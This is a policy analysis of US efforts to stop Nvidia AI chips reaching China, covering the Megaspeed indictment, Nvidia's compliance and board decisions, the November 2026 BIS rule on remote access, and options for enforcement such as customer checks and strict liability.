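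The government's account of the investigation is in the Justice Department's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE ON MEGASPEED* (2026), issued on 17 November. The two departments give this order of events:

- In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an investigation after its own monitoring found suspicious activity.
- In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
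- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list.
- The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed on site and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive.
- The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

Megaspeed kept buying between the first and third of these steps. Investigators sometimes have good reason to let a suspect continue, because a warning can prompt the suspect to destroy evidence, and Commerce may not have known enough in 2024 to justify stopping the sales. But Nvidia acted too late to stop any chips that went to China in those months.

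A "no sell" list is a company's own blacklist. It can take effect in a day, without the evidence a court would require, and Nvidia can ask the server makers that buy its chips to respect it. But unlike an entry on the BIS Entity List, it does not legally bind other sellers, and it does not affect chips the customer already has. Screening software matches names, so a listed company can avoid detection by having someone else place the order, unless the seller checks who is paying and where the machines will run. The list may well have stopped Megaspeed from buying openly, but it could not account for the roughly 50,000 imported chips that Nvidia had not located, some of which may have been at sites Nvidia did not visit.

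The transfer to the Justice Department is disputed. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), unnamed officials told the New York Times that Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Commerce investigators in August 2025. The lawyer reportedly cited permission from Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS. The case later moved to the Justice Department, which had requested it. Warren and Coons wrote that the investigation was reportedly "altered" after Nvidia's contacts with officials. Commerce replied that it had acted "strictly by the book".

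A company that has received a request for records has ordinary reasons to call the investigators, and the Justice Department, unlike BIS, can bring criminal charges. The complaint would be much more serious if Nvidia's call had led officials to narrow the inquiry or drop a line of questioning. In November two House Democrats, Sydney Kamlager-Dove and Gregory Meeks, asked Commerce for its communications with Nvidia to find out whether the company had influenced the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *House Democrats Seek Nvidia Records in Megaspeed Export Probe* (2026). The departments' joint statement does not describe the call. The charges of 8 December show at least that the criminal investigation continued.

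### The indictment of 8 December

A superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one, adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a 52-year-old Chinese citizen who runs an electronics company. It charges Shao, Liaw and Chang with one count each of conspiring to violate the Export Control Reform Act, to smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). The last offence covers deceit that obstructs a government agency's work, even if the government loses no money, so showing dummy servers to American inspectors could qualify. Liaw is awaiting trial before Judge Edgardo Ramos. Shao and Chang are fugitives, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

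Prosecutors allege that Shao financed server purchases, helped arrange shipments to China and used his companies to hide that he was ordering for Megaspeed and customers in China. In April 2025 Liaw allegedly texted him, "Thank you so much… for bringing big business!" Liaw then allegedly told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed. Some of the servers contained Nvidia's Blackwell chips. By then Commerce had been investigating Megaspeed for at least three months, and it requested Nvidia's records a month later.

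Liaw's defence could point out that selling to Megaspeed was not in itself a crime, because sales to Singapore or Malaysia did not generally need a licence at the time. Prosecutors will have to show that Liaw knew of something that made the sales illegal, and their best argument that he did is the front company. Nvidia had not yet blacklisted Megaspeed, which was buying its chips in its own name, so an honest seller had little need to route an order through Japan. The messages also help their case. In another exchange that month, Liaw referred to the "Megaspeed boss", which suggests that he knew whom Shao was working with but does not establish that he knew the servers were going to China.

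The indictment calls the boss "Owner-1", whose career, Farrell notes, matches Alice Huang's. She allegedly stepped down as managing director in November 2023 but "maintained a leadership role". The joint statement describes her as the chief executive whom BIS agents interviewed in June 2025, and the Korea Times says she led the company until that year. A seller who checked only the company's list of directors after November 2023 could therefore have concluded that she had left. By 8 December, prosecutors had charged neither her nor Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing.

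The government also made its most specific claim so far about military buyers in a chip case. Jamie McDonald, the US Attorney in Manhattan, said the defendants had diverted servers for Megaspeed and its customers, "including those with ties to the Chinese military". The Justice Department says one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. If prosecutors can show that the servers reached that company, they will have the evidence that the argument for the controls has mostly lacked. But Shao owns several companies, and he may have been trading in servers for internet companies instead. Customers with "ties" to the military could also be anything from an army laboratory to a university with a defence contract.

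Epoch AI counted the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations separately in its smuggling estimates, so if some of the Super Micro servers went to Megaspeed, it may have counted the same chips twice.

The first charges over purchases for Megaspeed came eighteen months after the inspection of June 2025 and two to three years after the inquiry opened. That is not unusually slow for a case with suspects in China and Taiwan, records in Singapore and a front company in Japan. But as in the Lui case, the servers could have done much of their useful work before the case reaches a jury. The charges may deter other sellers but cannot recover the lost time, so a great deal depends on what the companies themselves notice when an order arrives.

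### What Nvidia knew

Nvidia did not build the servers in the Liaw case, and prosecutors have not accused it of any offence. On 17 November fifteen national-security and AI-policy specialists wrote to Attorney General Todd Blanche, asking him to investigate whether Nvidia had kept selling to customers or middlemen after seeing evidence of diversion, or had "deliberately blinded itself to export control violations". The signatories included David Buckley, a former inspector general of the CIA, and Chris McGuire, the former Biden official who favours keeping the controls. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, organised the letter.

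The signatories argued that repeated attempts to route Nvidia's chips to China formed a pattern. This is weak evidence on its own, because Nvidia makes most of the world's AI chips, so most smuggled AI chips will be Nvidia's whether or not the company is careful. In several cases the smugglers allegedly went to great trouble to deceive the sellers, which they would not have needed to do if the sellers had asked no questions. A better argument would look at what Nvidia did after particular warnings, and the records that Commerce requested in May 2025 should help show that.

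On 1 December, Jensen Huang submitted a five-page statement to two House committees, which then questioned him in private. Stanciuc (2026), in *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*, reports that Huang believed Nvidia had complied with every export control. He said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. He also wrote that, "to the best of my knowledge", Megaspeed had not diverted chips. SiliconANGLE reported the next day that Huang had acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China.

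The word "believed" matters because the export regulations define knowledge more broadly than belief, so Huang's denial could be true and still leave the legal question open. Wilful blindness, however, requires more than carelessness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a person must believe a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. A company that had merely built a sales network in which it seldom learned who the final user was would probably not meet that test. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) makes roughly that criticism, that Nvidia grew rich without knowing where its chips went, which could be true without Nvidia having committed a crime.

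Two dates are awkward for Huang. In May 2025, the month Commerce asked for the Megaspeed records, he told reporters in Taipei that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to Bloomberg. Three months earlier, Singapore had charged three men with fraud over suspicious server sales. Then in June Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed, which shows that somebody at the company thought the risk serious enough to turn away a customer worth billions. The listing does not contradict Huang's statement of December 2026, because a company can blacklist a customer as a precaution without concluding that it is guilty. A report the week before that statement said Blackwell chips had also turned up in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang.

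Jensen Huang's personal relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials suspect of spying for China, matters mainly because he did not disclose it. When a chief executive has a close tie to someone who runs a large customer, a compliance department would normally want people who do not answer to him to review the account, but it cannot arrange this if it does not know about the tie. The relationship does not prove that Nvidia treated Megaspeed better than other buyers, but it makes it harder for Nvidia to rely on its own checks to show otherwise.

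Huang said he had not thought she was a spy and had not given her sensitive information. He also said the government had never given him a "defensive" briefing, in which officials warn someone that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting them. Warren and Coons cited reports that officials at the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department had known of concerns about Nvidia and Megaspeed but had not stopped the flow of chips. If both accounts are right, the government knew something that Huang, the person best placed to stop the sales, did not, and neither acted on it until June 2025.

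Senators questioned Huang in public on 3 December. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said the committee would find out "who knew what and when they knew it" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Huang of lying repeatedly to the public and to investors to justify his sales to China. Lawmakers from both parties were in effect accusing Nvidia of wilful blindness, though their accusations did not have to meet the legal test for it in *Global-Tech*.

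The Justice Department has been more favourable to Nvidia. A source told NBC News in November that the company was not the target of any existing national-security investigation. The department uses "target" for someone whom prosecutors have substantial evidence against and probably mean to charge, and "subject" for someone whose conduct they are still examining. If the source used the term in that sense, the remark does not rule out an inquiry into Nvidia. On 6 December, two days before the new indictment, Blanche said the department had no evidence that Nvidia was violating the law and called it a "good corporate citizen", according to Compliance Week's *Blanche defends Nvidia compliance program, blames third parties for chip diversion* (2026). Three weeks earlier, his department had told NBC that its general policy was not to discuss ongoing investigations. Blanche's remark does not bind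 prosecutors if evidence appears later, though a defence lawyer would certainly quote it.

### The board and Huang's return

Nvidia's directors began their own investigation before Congress questioned anyone. Nvidia announced that its independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting head of the Manhattan prosecutors' office now pursuing Liaw, on 10 November. Huang resigned two days later. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO 11 Days After Resignation* (2026) reports that the board voted unanimously to bring him back, which the company announced on 23 November. He is again president, chief executive and a director, and Colette Kress is again only chief financial officer.

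The board said it was satisfied with Huang's candour. According to Nvidia, it also said that information from senior US officials had made it confident that his return posed no risk to national security. But it reinstated him while Kim was still investigating, and promised only that the work would "proceed to conclusion". The directors may have had good commercial reasons to hurry, since the company had lost the man who had run it for three decades. Their decision has still made it harder for them to act on an unfavourable finding.

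On 17 November, while Kress was in charge, Nvidia's board set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee, with Suzanne Nora Johnson as chair and Stephen Neal and John Dabiri as the other members. The committee will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. An order for 1,000 servers can be placed, built and shipped between two meetings, so the directors will seldom stop a sale themselves. The company's trade-compliance and national-security teams now also report directly to the committee. This change is more useful because it lets them bypass an executive who wants a deal to go through.

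The same teams also report to the chief executive on day-to-day matters. Kress was in that role when Nvidia announced the arrangement. If the teams began reporting to Huang when he returned, the staff who decide whether a customer like Megaspeed is safe now answer partly to the person whose judgement of Megaspeed is under investigation. Nvidia is also looking for a chief compliance officer, a new post that will report to a different committee of the board. The officer could take a complaint about the chief executive to that committee, but Nvidia had not announced an appointment when it reinstated Huang.

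## November 2026: the rule on remote access and five more countries

A data-centre operator in Malaysia can help a Chinese AI developer by renting it servers that stay in Malaysia. This was generally legal until 19 November 2026. By ChinaTalk's estimate, renting abroad gave Chinese companies more than twice as much computing power as smuggling did.

Tencent, for example, rented 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s near Osaka from Datasection, a Japanese company that had moved from marketing services into AI. The three-year contract was worth more than $1.2 billion, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*. That is about $3 per chip per hour. Tencent would have needed a licence to buy even one B200, in China or in Japan, and BIS would have refused it by default. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called cloud access "a path of least resistance"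 for companies that could not import the chips.

### Why renting was not an export

The export regulations control goods, software and technology that move from one place or person to another. Someone who rents a chip sends data to it and gets results back, but the chip stays where it is. BIS therefore concluded in 2009 and 2014 that the regulations did not cover supplying computing power. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that BIS took a similar view of software. Letting a foreigner use a program on an American server was not an export, as long as the foreigner could not download the program or receive its code.

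Other rules made the legal position less certain. In May 2025 BIS warned that exporters might need a licence if they knew that a foreign cloud company would use the chips to train models for Chinese customers, and that the models would be used for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A cloud company seldom knows what a customer will do with a model, so whether a rental was lawful could depend on a fact that neither the cloud company nor its chip supplier could easily check.

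Congress was considering a more direct remedy, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over a network. The House passed it on 12 January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* says a widely perceived gap in BIS's powers helped the bill pass. According to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, two Republicans and two Democrats backed the Senate version. That version was still pending when the administration acted.

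The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced its rule on 16 November. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026).

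Jensen Huang had resigned from Nvidia four days earlier, and *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) described the rule as the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal may have hastened the rule, but work on it was already under way in August, when Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that officials might show companies a draft in September.

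BIS did not ask for comments before the rule took effect. Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act. The act exempts BIS from the usual duty to consult the public first and from most of the usual court review, so a company that objects to the rule has few ways to challenge it.

### How the rule reaches a rental

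BIS now requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer the chips themselves when the supplier knows that they will go into a data centre that gives a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) says that BIS now treats remote access as an export, but the rule is narrower than that. The 2009 opinion still applies in part, since renting out a smaller amount of computing power needs no licence. The rule also avoids much of the argument about BIS's authority over cloud services, because BIS has long restricted goods according to their end use.

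A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China. The rule also covers indirect access, so a Chinese developer can't escape it by renting through a reseller in Dubai. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects exporters and data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers. An exporter or data centre that avoids finding out can still have "knowledge" in the legal sense.

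BIS will consider licence applications for remote access case by case. This is more generous than its policy on selling the same chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary, where it still refuses applications by default. Tencent, for example, would have a better chance of getting permission to rent a thousand chips in Osaka than to buy them for a subsidiary there.

### Twelve million TPP

The rental limit is 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, meaning the total processing performance of all the chips that the data centre makes available to these companies. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit comes to

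12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips,

or 95 servers with eight chips each. For the B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, it is roughly 330 chips.

| Chips available to Chinese companies | Aggregate TPP | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 94 eight-chip H100 servers | 11.9 million | 99% |
| 95 eight-chip H100 servers | 12.03 million | 100.3% |
| 2,048 H800s, as DeepSeek reported using for V3 | 32.4 million | 270% |
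| 15,000 B200s, as in Tencent's Osaka contract | about 540 million | about 4,500% |

The limit is low for anyone who wants to train a leading model. At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to do 10^26 operations. But the rule restricts how many chips a customer can use at once, not how long they can use them. A cluster just under the limit would need between five and six months, instead of two, to do as much computing as DeepSeek reported for V3. A patient developer could therefore still train a model of early-2025 quality and do a good deal of smaller-scale research.

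An operator might try to stay under the limit by dividing a big cluster among several buildings, so BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s at each of several unconnected sites. This would work poorly for training one large model but well for answering users' questions, which each site can do alone.

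It would also be hard to do on a large scale. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies rented computing power abroad equal to about a million H100s. Keeping all of it under the limit would take more than 1,300 unconnected sites. According to SemiAnalysis, as reported by AIAIAI.FYI, Chinese laboratories may instead train their models at home and run them overseas. They may not need to rent chips to do the latter, because when a Chinese developer publishes a model's weights, a Singaporean cloud company can download them and serve its own customers.

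Training at home would require more chips in China, but Beijing has been keeping most of the H200s out. Chinese officials reportedly wanted companies to use their American chips outside the mainland, where Washington now limits their use.

### The exemption for recommender systems

BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which predict what a person will want to buy or watch next. Online shops and video apps run these systems on large numbers of AI chips, and BIS reasoned that they "do not pose the same national security threat" as the advanced models it wants to control. Without the exemption, an app like TikTok might have needed a licence to recommend videos to users in Jakarta.

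The exemption is hard to apply because it depends on what the chips are doing. The same H100 can rank videos in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon. An operator that rents out whole servers usually can't see its customers' programs, though patterns of power use and network traffic may give some clues. It would have to trust the customer or insist on monitoring, which a customer with trade secrets may object to.

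### Chips that suppliers have already sold

The licence requirement also applies after a chip's first sale. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 for local customers and decides in 2027 to rent 800 of them to Alibaba. Under the export regulations, a change in how someone uses a controlled item inside a foreign country can count as a transfer, even if the item stays in place. The Malaysian company would need a US licence, even if it had bought the chips second-hand and had never dealt with an American supplier.

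BIS also limited an exemption for foreign-made equipment. Its regulations usually don't cover American parts in a foreign product if they make up only a small share of its value, typically up to 25 per cent. Under the rule, a supplier that knows of a prohibited use can't claim this exemption by putting controlled chips into a larger foreign system.

Data centres that were already renting more than the limit to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect, to get a licence. The delay applies only to these existing services, although Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, reported that it applied to the whole rule. Shipments already on their way on 19 November have a shorter grace period, until 21 December 2026, if they meet certain conditions.

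Operators that continue without a licence after February will "face future export restrictions". This threat would worry a company that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation of chips more than one that has all the chips it needs and a three-year contract with a Chinese customer, though even the second company will want spare parts. BIS could also put an unlicensed operator on the Entity List, which would make banks and suppliers reluctant to deal with it.

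### Five more countries

The rule separately requires a licence to send AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, unless the customer is American. BIS says these countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

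The smuggling cases support the choice of Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, which were all alleged stops on the way to China. Trade records offer some evidence for including Indonesia. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) found that servers in the Indonesian and Malaysian records had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000. Ordinary servers cost far less, so many of these were probably AI servers. Brazil is harder to explain from the prosecutions, but the large data centre that TikTok has announced in the north-east of the country may be part of the reason. Japan is not on the list, although Tencent rented its B200s there and prosecutors say that Liaw used a Japanese front company.

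According to Stan, the exemption covers only customers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent, and it requires monthly reports to the government. Amazon, Microsoft and Google can therefore keep equipping their data centres in Singapore while a local competitor waits for BIS. Garekar calls this a two-tier system. The government has a reasonable argument for the distinction, because it can investigate an American company far more easily than a foreign one. But the distinction also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage, and in May 2025 BIS criticised the AI Diffusion Rule for giving countries second-class status.

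The rental limit also applies to American companies. If ByteDance's share of Oracle's cluster in Johor exceeds 12,000,000 TPP, Oracle needs a licence for it just as a Malaysian company would.

BIS also warned that it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict imports from them, require more licences or lower their standing in the export control system. It may also put individual companies on the Entity List or temporarily stop exports to them. BIS did not define toleration, which could range from protecting a smuggler to having too few customs inspectors.

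### Chip factories and the end of the Diffusion Rule

The November rule gives chip factories fewer ways to overcome the presumption that a modern processor is a controlled data-centre chip. The change applies when BIS has not approved or authorised the designer, and the designer or its parent is in a country to which AI chip exports need a licence. These countries now include the five new ones. A start-up in Singapore that designs processors for cars may therefore find it harder to get them made at TSMC, even if it has no connection with China. BIS said it wanted oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries, as Sophgo allegedly did to obtain dies for Huawei.

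BIS also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had never enforced. The repeal abolished the control code for the weights of advanced AI models, so an American developer can store its weights abroad without the security conditions the rule would have imposed. BIS restored the older list of countries to which chip exports need a licence and kept a few useful provisions of the rule, including an exception for chip manufacturers. Morrison Foerster call the formal repeal a major development because companies had been unsure for eighteen months which parts of the rule still applied.

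### Were the earlier rentals legal?

Morrison Foerster also warn that BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access before the rule. If BIS believes some of those arrangements already needed a licence, it could seek penalties for them.

One possible basis is the headquarters test. BIS describes the existing law as requiring a licence to export advanced chips "for" companies with Chinese parents. On a broad reading, that could include a data centre built and filled with chips for a single Chinese tenant, even if the tenant never owned any of them. On a narrow reading, the test covers only companies that receive the chips, which would exclude a tenant that logs in from Shanghai and receives only the results of its computations.

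The operators have a good answer to the broad reading. BIS had said twice that supplying computing power was not an export, and the Constitution generally requires the government to give people fair notice of what the law forbids before punishing them. Garekar reports that these data centres could legally serve Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent before the rule. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026) goes further in *AI*, calling Nvidia's route through Malaysia "legal by design" and arguing that the US government had chosen most of that system for good reasons.

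The new rule also helps the operators' case, because BIS would have had little need to write it if the old law had already covered their business. That argument is weaker for an operator that knew its tenant was working for the Chinese military, because BIS had warned about such customers in May 2025. Morrison Foerster advise companies to consider raising their concerns with BIS, particularly about the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centres. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

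### Halted shipments

Suppliers reacted before most of the deadlines. By 17 November, Nvidia was warning customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*). Nanos and colleagues cite a report in the Korean outlet Chosun Biz that Nvidia then told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four South-East Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they could not deliver servers already on order, and banks suspended loans for related projects.

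If these reports are accurate and the companies also stopped deliveries to American buyers, they went further than BIS required. That would not be surprising, because Nvidia's directors were investigating the chief executive's ties to a customer in the region, and the company could lose far more from another scandal than from a few weeks of missed sales.

AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis, the firm that employs Nanos, counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled since the rule. The figure combines different outcomes. A Malaysian operator that gets its licence in March will have lost a few months, while one that built a data centre for a Chinese tenant may have lost its whole business.

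Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. The new licence requirement complicates this too, because it covers sales within Malaysia or Singapore. A local buyer would need a licence, but an American cloud company would not, so American companies may be able to buy the chips cheaply.

Singapore's government responded within hours of the announcement. In a joint statement, two ministries said they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and discussing with American officials how to give Singaporean companies "trusted access" to chips. They added that they did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get around other countries' export controls.

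The statement was polite, but Singapore's home affairs ministry said that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its own investigation of server sales, despite repeated requests, especially over Super Micro. If that is correct, it would be awkward for Washington to punish Singapore for tolerating evasion. Garekar also saw a tension with American diplomacy. The United States wants South-East Asian countries to build their AI industries on American technology, but they may be less willing to do so if Washington can stop deliveries overnight.

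Analysts at SemiAnalysis had expected something like this. Four days before the announcement, Patel, Doug and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen* that they strongly believed in some restrictions on China, but that "poorly shaped ones are damaging to US interests". They were writing about the bill in Congress and similar legislation, not BIS's rule.

That bill could still matter, because the BIS rule does not cover data centres in the United States. Nanos and colleagues point out that a Chinese company may legally build one there and use it from abroad. The servers never leave the country, so export controls do not apply to them. A Chinese developer that loses its cluster in Johor in February could therefore look for one in Texas. The Remote Access Security Act aims to bring some of this use under export controls, which would require cloud companies to check their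 customers more carefully.

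## How far enforcement should reach into ordinary chip sales

Jensen Huang used to insist that nobody was diverting Nvidia's chips to China (CBS News, *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips*). On 3 December 2026 he conceded to senators that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). It is still disputed who should stop the smuggling and how much of the burden should fall on companies that obey the law. The government could hire more agents to catch smugglers and otherwise leave sales alone. It could hold sellers responsible for what their customers do. Or it could require a way to verify the location of exported chips, which would affect every foreign buyer.

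### More agents and paid informants

Hiring enforcement agents places no new requirements on honest companies. It is also consistent with the view, which Attorney General Todd Blanche expressed about Nvidia, that third parties are to blame for diversion. And it costs little by the standards of the chip industry. Congress gave BIS about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million two years earlier. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for 2027 (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). The bill in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million.

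In 2023 and 2024 BIS had about 150 agents. If each costs $350,000 a year, including travel and support, $100 million in new funding would pay for about 285 more and nearly triple the force. But BIS also needs licensing officers, inspectors abroad and better computers. Avellar and Grunewald judge that even $450 million would not be enough.

The new agents would also need to know which chips to investigate. "BIS has no idea which chips they should be targeting", Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters in 2025. An agent can follow a suspicious payment, but usually can't tell which of the many thousands of servers already in South-East Asia have moved since they arrived.

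Smuggling is too profitable for seizures alone to stop it. In October 2026, sellers in China were asking about $900,000 for a server with eight H200s, which costs roughly $300,000 elsewhere. At those prices, customs agents would have to seize two of every three servers before a smuggler stopped making money. The threat of prison is a stronger deterrent, but mainly for people in the United States, and most of the people who order the chips live in China.

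Informants could supply some of the missing leads. Prosecutors say the Super Micro group set out thousands of dummy servers, which would take many workers, any of whom could have called BIS. The Stop Stealing our Chips Act would reward people who report export violations and protect them from retaliation, according to Congress Docket. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, introduced the bill in April 2025, and the Senate passed it by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. The last action listed on wtfvote.us is that the House held it "at the desk", without sending it to a committee.

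As introduced, the bill would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that BIS collects. For the $252 million that Applied Materials agreed to pay, the award would be between $25 million and $76 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, has run a similar scheme since 2011. It received nearly 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, more than half of them from two people. BIS would therefore need staff to screen the tips it received.

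The rewards would also work best against big companies that can pay fines, because the money comes out of those fines. An employee at an American server maker would have a much stronger reason to report a violation than a clerk at a freight forwarder in Kuala Lumpur that may vanish before BIS can collect anything.

### Making sellers answer for their customers

The major distributors of AI chips, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, rarely deal with the final customer. They supply resellers around the world, many of them small firms. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert the chips.

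BIS explains what this requires of companies in its "Know Your Customer" guidance. A warning sign, or "red flag", creates a duty to inquire. Companies also may not "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the goods. But the standard works best when someone has written down what he knew, and a salesman who never asks leaves investigators little evidence.

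#### The Cadence case

In July 2025 Cadence Design Systems, a Californian company that makes software and hardware for designing chips, agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate export controls and to pay more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties. Its customer was the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university that has been on the Entity List since February 2015.

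Cadence admitted selling design tools to the university under another name, the Central South CAD Center. Employees at its Chinese subsidiary knew who the customer was, and some hid it from the company's compliance staff. A few months after the listing, the head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive".

American law generally holds a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. Cadence could therefore be guilty even though its compliance staff had been deceived. The $140 million in penalties was about three times the $45 million of sales involved, but Cadence takes in that amount in about eleven days. The Justice Department announced no charges against individual employees that day. Cadence accepted three years of probation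 and promised to improve its compliance programme.

Proving knowledge was unusually easy in this case. The buyer was on the Entity List, the seller dealt with it directly, and an email showed that a manager understood the problem. A chip designer whose products pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller has no direct contact with the final user. If nobody in the chain asks who that user is, there may be no email showing that anyone knew.

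#### A distributor with a doubtful order

Suppose a distributor in Dallas gets an order from a hosting company in Manila for 40 eight-chip H200 servers at $300,000 each, or $12 million in all. Exports of these chips to the Philippines don't ordinarily need a licence. But the buyer set up its website two months ago, wants delivery to a freight forwarder, doesn't want installation or warranty service, and will pay from a bank in Hong Kong.

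Under the present rules, the distributor has to question the buyer. It might first ask for the data centre lease and a contract for the roughly 400 kilowatts the servers would use, then ask where the payment is coming from. If the payment comes from a parent company in Hong Kong, the sale needs a licence under the headquarters test, even if every server stays in Manila. If the buyer won't answer, the distributor should refuse the order or apply for a licence. If it ships anyway and the servers turn up in Shenzhen, BIS can treat the unanswered questions as evidence of knowledge.

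The distributor's profit might be 3 per cent of the sale, or $360,000, and the largest civil penalty would be $24 million. A distributor that considered only money would refuse the order only if it saw more than a 1.5 per cent chance of paying the full penalty. If it thinks BIS catches fewer than one such sale in a hundred, the present rules give it little financial reason to ask questions.

Mandatory customer checks would take away that choice. Avellar and Grunewald propose requiring exporters in high-risk cases to collect the buyer's registration, owners, directors, intended use and data-centre addresses, and to screen them against the government's lists. The exporter would file a form stating that it had verified the owners and resolved any red flags, and a BIS-accredited auditor could review the work. The distributor in Dallas would break the rule by skipping the checks, whether or not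 the servers ever left Manila, so BIS would not have to prove anyone's state of mind.

Checks also have weaknesses. Screening software finds only the owners that appear in its records, and a patient smuggler can buy an established hosting company. If the duty applies only above a certain number of chips, a dishonest exporter can fail to report a customer who has exceeded that number. Avellar and Grunewald would have BIS compare the forms with export filings to find these omissions, but BIS would need better software. Still, most of the companies in the smuggling indictments were not very elaborate. A seller who had asked Janford Realtor for its power contract, for example, would probably have learned enough to become suspicious.

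Opponents of chip tracking tend to prefer this approach. Hoefer, in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, recommends smarter customer vetting, tighter oversight of resellers and closer monitoring of cloud computing. These measures are less visible to foreign governments than a tracking requirement, and American companies already have staff who do similar work.

#### Liability without fault

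Strict liability would make the seller pay if its chips reached China, however careful it had been. BIS can already fine a company for its own unlicensed export, even if the company made an honest mistake. Strict liability would also hold the company liable for a customer's later export.

| Standard | Distributor ignored the red flags | Distributor checked properly but the buyer lied |
|---|---|---|
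| Knowledge | Liable if it was aware of a high probability of diversion | Not liable |
| Mandatory checks | Liable for skipping them, even if the chips stay put | Not liable |
| Strict liability | Liable if the chips reach China | Liable if the chips reach China |

This approach is attractive because the company chooses its own precautions. It could inspect customers, lease the servers instead of selling them, or install tracking software, and it would have a reason to find whatever works best for the least money. Officials would not have to write a checklist of precautions that smugglers could study.

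The burden would fall unevenly, though. If buyers divert 1 per cent of sales, BIS detects a quarter of those cases and the penalty is twice the value of the sale, the seller's expected cost is 0.01 × 0.25 × 2, or 0.5 per cent of revenue. Nvidia could easily absorb that, but a distributor with a 3 per cent margin would lose a sixth of its profit. In a country where buyers divert 5 per cent, the cost would rise to 2.5 per cent of revenue, or five-sixths of that distributor's profit. Distributors would leave such countries or raise their prices, which would also hurt honest buyers there.

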